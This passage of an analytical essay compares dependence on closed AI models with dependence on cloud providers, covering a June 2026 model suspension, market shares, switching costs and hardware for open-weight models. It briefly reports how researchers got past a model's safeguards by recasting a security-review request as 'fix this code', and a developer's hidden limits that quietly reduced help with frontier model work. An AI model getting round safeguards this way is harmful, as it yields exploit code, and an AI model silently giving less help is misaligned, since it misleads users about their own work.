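Amodei's remark about hosting raises a different problem for defenders of open release. A company that downloads a model but has to rent machines from Amazon to run it has exchanged one large supplier for another. The blogger Gupta, writing about K3, says that openness at this scale is "a licensing property more than a deployment one". The licence lets anyone run the model, but few organisations own the hardware needed to do so.

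Cloud companies sell access to open-weight models through their own services. In August 2025 Amazon began offering OpenAI's open-weight models through its AI services, and its cloud chief, Matt Garman, presented this as giving customers "the freedom to select the right tools", according to CRN's *AWS CEO*. Microsoft's Foundry service lists more than 11,000 open and closed models from many developers. Sofi observes that customers can choose any of them, but the surrounding tools, the billing and the infrastructure for running the model all belong to Azure.

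Sofi uses this point to criticize Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who argued in June 2026 that companies should be able to replace one model with another. Nadella wants each company to own its "learning loop", meaning its data, its record of which answers worked, and the tests and workflows built around the model. Sofi agrees that this protects a company from its model supplier. But companies usually build these things with a cloud provider's storage and tools, so they may come to depend more on that provider's platform as changing models gets easier. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* likewise describes Microsoft's support for open weights as a way to sell more cloud services.

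Many customers already treat their choice of cloud as more fixed than their choice of model. Stratechery reports that many large companies cared above all about getting models on the cloud they already used. This hurt OpenAI while Azure was the only big cloud to offer its closed models, and helped Anthropic, whose models were available on more than one. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that other clouds could sell OpenAI's products.

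But Amazon's offer of OpenAI's open-weight models in 2025 also illustrates the other side's point. At the time, Azure was the only large cloud with built-in access to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed model. Amazon did not need an arrangement with OpenAI to offer the open-weight models, because anyone could host them. Customers who used these models through the cloud could therefore choose which provider to depend on.

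Closed models run on cloud machines as well. A business that uses one depends on both the developer and whoever runs the machines, while a business that runs an open model on rented machines depends only on the cloud provider for continued service. When Anthropic suspended its models in June 2026, its customers lost access even though the cloud was working normally. If dependence on the cloud is as tolerable as the reply assumes, a company that runs an open model on rented machines has only a dependence it already accepts. Together, the claims that the cloud is tolerable and that open models need it anyway make a fairly good case for open models.

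The claim that businesses already depend on cloud providers is also too broad. Brookings points out that open-weight models can run locally, with less delay and more reliability than a service reached over the internet. This is realistic for small models and for organisations with their own data centres, but much less so for a model the size of K3. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that runs a model itself escapes the developer's control but may still need a cloud provider, scarce chips and outside security updates. Escaping the developer's control is worth more if the company can easily leave its cloud provider.

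### The cloud as a mistake to avoid repeating

Competition authorities in several countries do not share the reply's premise that dependence on the cloud has turned out well. Ramzanali draws on investigations in the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, to identify five features that weaken competition in the cloud market: concentration, vertical integration, conglomerate effects, opaque pricing and high switching costs.

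Vertical integration means that one company operates at several stages of the same business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google design chips, run data centres, offer AI models and sell applications, so they compete with companies that have to rent machines from them. They also invest in those companies. By 2025 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google's parent company held 14% of Anthropic. A provider in this position may favour its partners. Ramzanali cites an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, which found that one large provider had moved a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner.

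Conglomerate effects come from the same companies' unrelated businesses, which can help them keep cloud customers. Amazon reportedly agreed to carry the HBO Max streaming service on its Fire TV devices only if the service's owner, WarnerMedia, extended its cloud contract. A smaller cloud company could not have made that demand, even with a better or cheaper service.

On this reading, the first premise of the reply is true but supports a different conclusion. Businesses accepted heavy dependence on a few cloud providers, and authorities have since spent years working out how to reduce it, partly through laws on switching providers. Many customers chose a provider early, when credits and discounts made it look cheap, and found out later how much leaving would cost. Companies are now making similar choices about AI models. If regulators treat the cloud's history as proof that such dependence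 is ordinary, they may later have to work out how to reduce it for AI too.

Discourse Magazine disputes that the cloud market needs repair. It argues that concentration is only moderate, and that rules forcing providers to treat all products alike, or stopping them from selling several layers together, would ignore the benefits of a combined service. It also notes that two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of their own agency's report because they thought it speculated about future harm. Ramzanali argues for legislation that would separate the cloud businesses from their parent companies' other interests, so he has reason to present the market's faults as strongly as he can. But he is not the only source for the findings on switching costs, and the reply depends on those costs being low, since otherwise customers' acceptance of the cloud would not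 count as a free choice.

The warning helps defenders of open weights only up to a point, because the cloud itself runs largely on open-source software. Ramakrishnan estimates that around 90% of public cloud infrastructure uses Linux, the free operating system. Anyone may copy Linux, but three companies still came to dominate the cloud because customers could not easily leave the data, tools and contracts built around it. Ramakrishnan argues that open source at least stopped a single proprietary product from controlling every layer of the market. Open weights could similarly prevent a few developers from controlling AI models, while leaving the companies that host them as powerful as before. To avoid repeating the cloud's history, a government would have to make hosting services easier to leave, whatever it decided about model weights.

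## Whether depending on a closed model is like depending on a cloud provider

The reply assumes that a business depends on a closed model much as it depends on a cloud provider. This is only partly true, and the table below compares the two kinds of dependence on six points.

| | Cloud provider | Developer of a closed model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Three have most of the market | Three have most of the market, but their shares change quickly | Mostly |
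| Ease of substitution | Slow and expensive | Usually easier, though models behave differently | Closed models are easier to replace |
| Control over permitted uses | Mainly account rules | Account rules, plus training and filters that affect each request | Poorly |
| Exposure to government orders | Customers can restart on another provider's machines | One order can remove a model from every cloud | Poorly |
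| Supplier as competitor or observer | Often competes with customers, but can store data it cannot read | Often competes with customers, and has to read requests to answer them | For competition, yes; for observation, less so |
| Harm to outsiders from the alternative | Small | Possibly large | No |

Much of the evidence comes from the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### The suspension of June 2026

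Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude and has invested in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, describes the method, citing the security specialist Katie Moussouris. The safeguards blocked requests to review code for security issues. But when asked to "fix this code", in a process that took several manual steps, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's security team reported this to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026).

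On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees and people living in the United States. The order could apply to people inside the country because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border.

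The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because businesses also send requests to Claude automatically from their own software. When a bank's software sends a request, Anthropic can't tell which employee or customer is behind it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that companies might have to control this kind of indirect access too.

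Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding, arguing that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

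Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a day after Lutnick withdrew the controls and about 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited slightly longer.

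In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick warnings about serious flaws in their safeguards. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so customers got back a slightly different model from the one they had lost.

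Most of them had probably not lost much. Forrester points out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too little time for most large companies to build it into their products. Anthropic's other models kept working, and new requests reportedly went to Opus 4.8 automatically, although sessions already under way ended in errors.

Security teams objected most strongly. On 14 June more than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their letter, which said the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers could make full use of such models.

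Some customers began looking at open models. Developers told The Information that they had been "burned" by building apps on closed models such as Fable 5, only to lose access to them soon after release. But the shift had started earlier, and price was another cause. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that Chinese companies had made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the previous week, and that a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Nobody seems to have counted how many customers changed supplier because of the suspension, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of price.

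### Number of suppliers

By one estimate, Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together account for 88% of the language model services that American businesses buy through APIs. The estimate comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It is based on a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers at companies already using AI, who reported what share of their AI work each model did. Menlo weighted the answers by company size and checked them against public financial data.

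The number approximates share of spending, according to a note in the report, although one sentence calls it a share of "usage". It is also a year old, covers only the United States, and comes from an investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. A survey by a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The two surveys differ on which company leads, but the same three companies dominate in both.

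On this evidence, the model market is at least as concentrated as the cloud market, where the top three providers have 63%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the cloud figure is worldwide and covers a much broader set of services. Open models had only 11% of the business market in Menlo's survey, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had about 1%. The survey predates K3, so open models' share may well be higher now.

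Market shares are much less settled among closed-model developers than among cloud providers. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. The leading cloud companies' combined share hardly changed over a similar period. Other developers are also trying to enter the market. PitchBook (2026) describes a price war in which Meta sold its Muse Spark model near or below cost, though PitchBook's analysts doubt that customers gain much, because a cheaper model that fails more often can cost more per finished task.

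Amodei was describing this kind of market when he made the comparison with the cloud in the interview with Patel. Patel had asked how AI companies would make a profit if they always had to spend more on the next model. Amodei answered that so few companies can afford to compete that prices will stay above costs. Even someone with $100 billion would have to match the skills of the existing companies, and their entry would lower everyone's profits, including their own.

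He called this a Cournot equilibrium, after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Cournot's model, a few companies sell the same product, and each decides how much to supply while taking the others' output as given. The price falls as more companies enter, but it stays above cost when there are only a few. Suppose a unit of AI service costs $10 to supply, nobody would pay more than $50, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. A single company would charge $30. Three equal companies would each charge $20, and a fourth would bring the price down to $18. If a government kept that fourth company out, customers would pay $2 more per unit.

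Amodei then weakened the comparison by calling the cloud "very undifferentiated" and saying that models differ more from one another. In his view, Claude, GPT and Gemini are each good at different things, even at different kinds of coding. A customer that needs one model's particular strengths has fewer real alternatives than there are suppliers, and that model's supplier can charge more. Amodei was explaining why AI companies could be profitable, and part of his explanation was that customers cannot easily replace them.

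### Ease of substitution

Even so, closed models look easier to replace than cloud providers. A company that changes models can leave its databases and most of its software in place and send its requests to a different address. *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), by the business payments company Ramp, described switching costs in AI as low. Of Ramp's customers that used Anthropic or OpenAI, 52% used both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI supplier.

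A company that pays two suppliers may still be unable to do without one of them. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic's breakout month*, suggests two reasons why companies pay both. Engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, or a company may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. In the first case, each team could still be stuck if its model disappeared. The Decoder (2026) also warns that Ramp's index tracks which companies pay a supplier, not how much they spend or use.

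However, in an earlier survey from mid-2025, Menlo found that only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). This is consistent with the large changes in market share if most of those changes came from new spending. Business spending on models grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. A supplier that started with half the market, kept all of that revenue and won no new spending would have ended with only 21%. Customers may therefore readily choose a different supplier for new work but be slow to move existing work.

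Testing is the slow part of switching models. A hospital that has checked one model's summaries of patient notes, for example, would need to check the next model's too. Forrester notes that models behave differently, so a company has to redesign some of its software before it can send the same work to either of two models. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check their promises to customers, limits on where data may go and industry rules, among other things, before moving work from Fable 5 to another model.

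A company may also depend on a model without knowing it. If its customer service software uses Fable 5, the company loses part of that service when Anthropic suspends the model, even though it has no contract with Anthropic. Forrester therefore recommends asking software vendors which models they use and whether they have tested a replacement. This hidden dependence closely resembles that of businesses that discovered during Amazon's 2025 outage how much of their software ran on Amazon.

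The reply is fairly strong on this point. A business that accepts how hard it is to leave its cloud provider has less reason to worry about being able to leave a closed model, as long as another good model is available.

### Control over permitted uses

A cloud provider mainly decides whom to accept as a customer. Amazon, for example, removed the social network Parler from its servers in January 2021 over violent posts. The developer of a closed model can also turn customers away, and it can decide request by request what to help with.

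When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, and at first users could not see when the limits applied. After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic made the limits visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits are worse for a customer than an open refusal. If a model refuses, the customer can try another one, but if it gives less help without notice, the customer may conclude that the problem is hard or that its own engineers are at fault.

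Even visible safeguards cause problems for legitimate users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A software company fixing its own login page might have its requests blocked and passed to the weaker Opus 4.8, even though the precaution mostly protects other people.

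The most powerful customer to face this control was the US military. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump responded in February by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the government. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

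The dispute shows how much more a model developer can control than a cloud provider usually does, though many people will be glad that a company can refuse to help with mass surveillance. Defence contractors that were happy with Claude and with Anthropic's terms also had to stop using it for government contracts, because Anthropic and the government disagreed.

Depending on a closed model differs in kind from depending on a cloud provider because the model's supplier can change, from week to week, which of a company's tasks the model will do. A company can accept that Amazon might close its account and still object to this.

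### Exposure to government orders

Governments can interfere with cloud services as well. In July 2026, American officials discussed banning the country's cloud companies from dealing with Chinese AI developers. But a customer that loses its cloud provider can start again with another if it has kept copies of its software and data, while one that loses access to a closed model has no copy of the model to run elsewhere.

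Using several clouds doesn't protect a customer from losing access to a closed model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, the model disappeared from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as from Anthropic's own service. A customer couldn't have relied on its contract or on advance notice either. Forrester observes that a model can now become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the supplier's competence, and that the law may forbid the supplier to warn anyone.

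Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The risk may be larger than one case in several years of commercial AI suggests, because the officials' reasoning could apply to companies other than Anthropic. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. An unnamed source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

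If the government applies such a standard, the risk spreads to other developers as they catch up. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumed in June that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. One decision about what counts as dangerous could then stop the best models from several companies at once. Gordon points out that organisations outside the United States could lose all of the best American models this way. In the week of the suspension, Japan was considering OpenAI as an alternative, which would have protected it from trouble at Anthropic but not from a wider American order.

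Buying from another country does not remove the problem either. Forrester calls the instinct to do so "understandable and wrong", because European and Chinese models are subject to their own governments. It recommends using more than one supplier, testing replacements in advance and continuing to explore models that a company can run itself.

### What a second supplier is worth

How much each precaution helps depends on whether suppliers are likely to fail together. A simple formula makes this easier to see:

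expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off × days until service is restored or replaced × loss per day

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of losing its main model, a cut-off lasts 20 days, and each day without any model costs $100,000. With one closed supplier, the expected loss is 0.10 × 20 × $100,000, or $200,000 a year.

Suppose the company adds a second closed supplier and needs one day to switch. Two 20-day cut-offs overlap only if they start within 20 days of each other, so if the suppliers fail independently, the chance that the second is also down during the first one's cut-off is about 10% × 40/365, or 1%. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that the company loses the full 20 days if the cut-offs overlap. Otherwise it loses one day. The company therefore loses an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 1.2 days, per cut-off, and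 its expected yearly loss falls by about 94%, to about $12,000.

If an order cuts off both suppliers, having a second one doesn't help. The company waits 20 days, and its expected loss is again $200,000.

A third company has one closed supplier and keeps an open-weight model ready on machines that the order does not affect. It loses the full daily amount for the two days it needs to switch, then 20% of that amount for the other 18 days because the open model is somewhat worse. The total is 2 + 0.2 × 18, or 5.6 full days of losses, and the expected loss is $56,000. The result is the same whether the order stops one closed supplier or all of them.

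| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss if closed suppliers fail independently | Expected yearly loss if one order stops them all |
|---|---|---|
| One closed supplier | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Two closed suppliers | $12,000 | $200,000 |
| One closed supplier and an open-weight fallback | $56,000 | $56,000 |

With these numbers, a second closed supplier protects better against ordinary failures, while the open model protects better against a broad order. The open model becomes the better choice overall once about one in four cut-offs would stop both closed suppliers. That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be higher if the open model were much weaker, or if the table included the cost of keeping machines ready. A company that could not survive 20 days without a model might also pay more for protection than its average loss would justify.

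The June suspension fits the first column better than the second. It affected two models from one company, and a customer could have moved to GPT-5.5 the same evening or stayed with Anthropic and used Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 was 10% less useful for the customer's work, using it for 19 days was equivalent to going without a model for about two days. The suspension therefore mainly showed the danger of relying on a single model. People who cite it as proof that businesses need open weights are basing their argument on what the government might do next, which is a reasonable worry given what the official told Axios.

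### The supplier as competitor and observer

Both cloud companies and model developers sell products that compete with their customers' products. Amodei told Patel that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began as an internal project in early 2025. It became popular among Anthropic's engineers, so the company decided to sell it. Anthropic now competes with companies that pay it for access to Claude for their own programming tools, and it knows more than they do about which models are coming and what they will cost.

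That is similar to Amazon selling its own software on a cloud that rival software companies rent. But Anthropic's limits on helping with frontier model development show that a model developer can build restrictions into its product that also hold back competitors. The company presented these limits as safeguards. Whatever the motive, a startup that wanted to use Fable 5 to train a rival model had to accept the limits or use another model.

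Cloud providers and closed-model developers differ more in how much of their customers' data they can read. A cloud provider can store files that only the customer can decrypt, although it is harder to keep data encrypted while software is using it. The developer of a closed model normally has to process each request in readable form to answer it. Those requests may include a company's source code, legal questions and business plans, with clear descriptions of what the company is trying to do.

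The supplier's policy determines what happens to that information afterwards, and the policy can change. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' requests and answers for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers". According to Privacy Pointers' *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, the rule reportedly overrode agreements some businesses had negotiated for Anthropic to keep nothing. Those businesses had to choose between the best model and the terms they had negotiated. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced new privacy safeguards for business users with the next version.

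This suggests that customers have some influence when they complain. It also shows that a developer's safety measures can conflict with its customers' privacy. The developer has to keep and review past requests to detect an attacker who splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking pieces.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The comparison fails for the risks that each alternative creates for other people. A company that leaves the cloud buys its own servers. If it manages them badly, it could lose its customers' data, and hackers might use its machines to attack someone else. These harms are real, but they are limited to what can go wrong with one company's machines, and the move doesn't give anyone else a new ability.

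The alternative to a closed model is one with published weights, but a developer cannot publish weights only for insurance companies. Someone who wants to break into the insurer's systems can download them too. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. InfoQ reported that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Defenders can use the model to find and fix such issues, but an attacker who runs it first could exploit them.

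Anthropic tries to control who benefits by vetting the users of Mythos 5 and by filtering and monitoring the use of Fable 5, all on machines that it controls or can impose conditions on. An equally capable model with published weights would come without this vetting, filtering or monitoring.

An open release is not necessarily dangerous, because the danger it adds depends on what the model can do that existing tools cannot. According to Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7, which anyone could already download, could also find the flaws that led to the June order. Keeping Fable 5 from the public would therefore have done little to prevent people from finding those particular flaws.

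The cloud comparison can help a government estimate how much customers would lose if it restricted open weights, but not how much harm the restriction would prevent. The decision depends on both. A government would have no reason to restrict a small open model that helps nobody do serious harm, even if depending on closed models cost businesses nothing. But if a model could help a stranger disable a power grid, a government might accept a great deal of dependence to keep the weights private.

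## Whether holding the weights ends the dependence

A company that downloads Kimi K3 no longer needs Moonshot's permission to run it. It still needs machines, people to maintain them and, before long, a newer model. Holding the weights helps a lot with some of these needs and very little with others.

| Dependence on | What holding the weights changes | What remains | How soon trouble would hurt |
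|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer cannot withdraw or alter the copy | Flaws and habits that training left in the weights | Slowly |
| The host | The user can take the same model elsewhere | The host can raise prices, see data or end the service | At once, until the user moves |
| The chip maker | Nothing | The user needs chips, repairs and software | Over years, as machines age or demand grows |
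| Future releases | Nothing | The developer, or its government, decides whether to publish the next model | Over months, as other models improve |

### What the developer still influences

A company running K3 on its own machines would keep working through an interruption like the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models. But the developer's earlier choices remain in the weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models come with some political discipline built in. A French newspaper could run K3 on its own servers and still get evasive answers about Chinese politics.

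The newspaper can try to train such habits away, though K3's size makes this hard. Retraining every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer stores a proposed correction and a record of past corrections alongside each weight. For K3 that comes to about 45 terabytes, nearly 30 times the size of the download. A cheaper method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Many more companies could afford it, and it works well for teaching a model a house style or a narrow task, but it helps less with a flaw that nobody outside Moonshot knows about.

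### The machines K3 needs

Moonshot's model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, confirming the reported size. At four bits each, they should take up about 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes. More than half of the difference comes from the number format, which NVIDIA identifies as MXFP4. It adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, bringing the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest is presumably parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely. Storing the weights at eight bits each would take 2.8 terabytes, and there is little reason to do so because Moonshot prepared K3 for four-bit weights in the later stages of training.

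K3 uses 104 billion of its weights, less than 4%, for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which a small part of the model selects the groups of weights to apply to each token. This saves a lot of computing but no memory, because all the groups have to be kept in memory in case the next token uses different ones.

Nvidia's B300, a recent data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six of them can hold the downloaded weights. The chips usually come in servers of eight, with 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. This leaves about 0.7 terabytes for the data the model keeps about conversations in progress. With the older H200, which has 141 gigabytes, the weights alone would need twelve chips and therefore two servers.

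Assuming a B300 costs $60,000 including its share of the server, the hardware to run K3 costs about half a million dollars, though large buyers negotiate their own prices. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need "millions of dollars in hardware" to run at full capacity. Both figures can be right, because a company with thousands of users needs several servers and probably a spare.

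Some open models are far smaller. According to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, which has 30 billion weights and runs on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics chip.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Machine | Rough hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published, about 4 bits | 1.56 terabytes | One server with eight B300s | $500,000 |
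| Kimi K3 at 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | Two such servers | $1 million |
| Muse Glimmer at 4 bits | 15 gigabytes | One good desktop computer | A few thousand dollars |

A dental practice could run Muse Glimmer on its own premises without depending on a host. But Muse Glimmer is about a hundredth the size of K3 and will presumably do worse on hard tasks, so the models that are easiest to run independently are also the least able to replace a frontier model.

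### Why many users will rent

Even a company that can afford a server for K3 may save money by paying someone else to run the model. Suppose the half-million-dollar server lasts four years, so the hardware costs $125,000 a year, and power, space and staff cost the same again. The total is $250,000 a year. At Moonshot's list prices, a million tokens cost $6 on average if the company uses three tokens of input for each token of output. The company would have to use about 42 billion tokens a year, or 114 million a day, before its own server became cheaper, and even more if competing hosts charge less than Moonshot. A host can reach that volume by combining requests from many customers.

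Paying a host to run an open-weight model brings back some of the dependence. theCUBE Research gives open weights eight out of ten for control over who runs and secures the system, but says a company that uses a managed service will "quietly re-open the door you just closed". That is true for privacy and sudden cut-offs, since a host can read requests and close accounts. But the customer keeps more bargaining power than this suggests, because it can get the same model elsewhere.

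*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that sixteen hosts on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. A customer who moves between two of the sixteen keeps the same model and so avoids most of the testing that makes changing models slow. The right to exit is easiest to use in this situation. K3's size probably reduces the number of hosts that offer it, since small hosts may not own suitable machines.

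The hosts' location also matters. Mozilla reports that 47 countries restrict foreign processing of critical work. A hospital in one of them could ask a local company to host K3, without waiting for the developer of a closed model to offer it there. Sixteen hosts in one country would protect the hospital from a price rise, but that country's government could still order all of them to drop the model.

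### How much people use open models

The Linux Foundation figures that Ramakrishnan cites also come from the study by Nagle and Yue. Yue works at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Nagle works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Linux Foundation, which signed the industry letter. They collected daily data on each model available through OpenRouter from May to September 2025. The data covered just under 1% of the market for running language models. They estimated revenue by multiplying the tokens each model processed by the lowest price any host charged for it.

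Open models accounted for about a fifth of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. Weighted by use, their score on a test of PhD-level science questions was about 90% of the closed models' score. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. If all of that work had moved to the better open models, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They scaled this up to a potential saving of about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That figure is a large extrapolation from less than 1% of the market, and the calculation compares models only on price and benchmark scores, leaving out reliability, support and trust.

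The study cannot determine why customers stayed with closed models. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and wariness of foreign models. OpenRouter offers every model through one interface, so the technical work of switching can explain only part of why customers stayed. Some may not have wanted to retest their products with a new model. Others may have found the closed models better in ways that benchmarks miss, in which case an open model is a weaker fallback than its scores suggest.

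OpenRouter's data also doesn't cover models that people run on their own machines, or large companies that buy directly from closed developers. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's customers are keener on open models than most users are, because they chose a service designed for trying different models.

By mid-June 2026, open models had overtaken closed models on OpenRouter. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles daily figures for the ten largest labs, shows closed models leading 60 to 40 in March and open models leading by the same margin in mid-June. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz found open models at 69.1% in a separate snapshot. Most of the growth came from Chinese models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of OpenRouter's tokens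 in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

This suggests that developers who can easily change models do so once the open ones are good enough, which makes the threat to leave more believable. But in token counts, sorting a million emails counts the same as difficult programming that uses as many tokens. Revenue would be a better guide to what customers value, but the available figures are confusing. Mozilla credits open models with a third of usage and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative pairs the same 4% with 20% of usage, almost exactly what Nagle and Yue found in 2025, so the 4% may predate the shift towards open models.

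### From trial to production

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a finished product or working system, compared with 63% for closed models.

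These are percentages of developers, although news coverage has treated them as success rates. Business Standard (2026), for example, wrote that 51% of organisations adopting open models had got them into production. A developer who counts towards both figures may have a closed model in one product and an open model in another. Of everyone surveyed, about 40% had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one, so the overall difference is small. The survey did not measure how much work each model did.

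Developers who used open models rarely complained about the models' quality. They commonly had trouble deploying, scaling and updating the models, and managing the machines and their cost. A supplier of closed models or a host takes over most of this work.

The survey suggests that large companies have little advantage over small ones in running open models. Among professional developers, the share running open models in production rose only from 53% in small businesses to 57% in large enterprises, while the share running closed models rose from 54% to 73%. SlashData concludes that money and expertise are not the main barrier, and that better tools would help more than better models. Another possibility is that large companies have the expertise but would rather depend on a supplier they can call and hold responsible when the system fails. Business Standard also reports that AI projects supported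 by an established technology vendor reach production 67% of the time.

### Dependence on chips

Whether a company runs K3 itself or pays a host, the model needs advanced chips. Nvidia cannot recall a chip it has sold as easily as Anthropic can suspend a model, so this dependence mostly matters when a company needs to add or replace chips, but a government can still exploit it. A ministry in Malaysia could download K3 in an afternoon over a fast connection, but it may then have to wait for an American licence for the servers under the Commerce Department's November rule.

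AMD and other chip makers also support K3's number format, so the format does not tie K3 to Nvidia. But much of the software for running large models works best on Nvidia's chips, so switching manufacturers takes skilled engineering.

Another Lawfare article compares China's open models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to developing countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it could no longer do without. Open weights could create a similar dependence, the article argues, by drawing countries into the chips, cloud services and other technology around them. The comparison fits a country that takes all of these from China as a package, but it fits less well for one that runs K3 on American chips in its own data centre, because that country can replace the model and keep everything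 else.

### Who pays for the next model

*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes China's emphasis on open development partly to sustained state support and partly to American limits on chips. Webster adds that publishing weights brings Chinese startups attention, investors and staff, and gets other companies to run models that the startups lack the chips to serve themselves.

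These reasons could disappear. The blog post *Open Weight Durability*, from September 2026, argues that open releases do not pay for themselves and depend on temporary conditions, such as heavy investment in AI and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. It argues that a Chinese lab that overtook them would probably keep its weights private, because it could then charge for access. No Chinese lab has been far enough ahead to test this prediction. The post describes chip makers such as Nvidia, and developers that charge for adapting models to a customer's needs, as more promising sources of open models.

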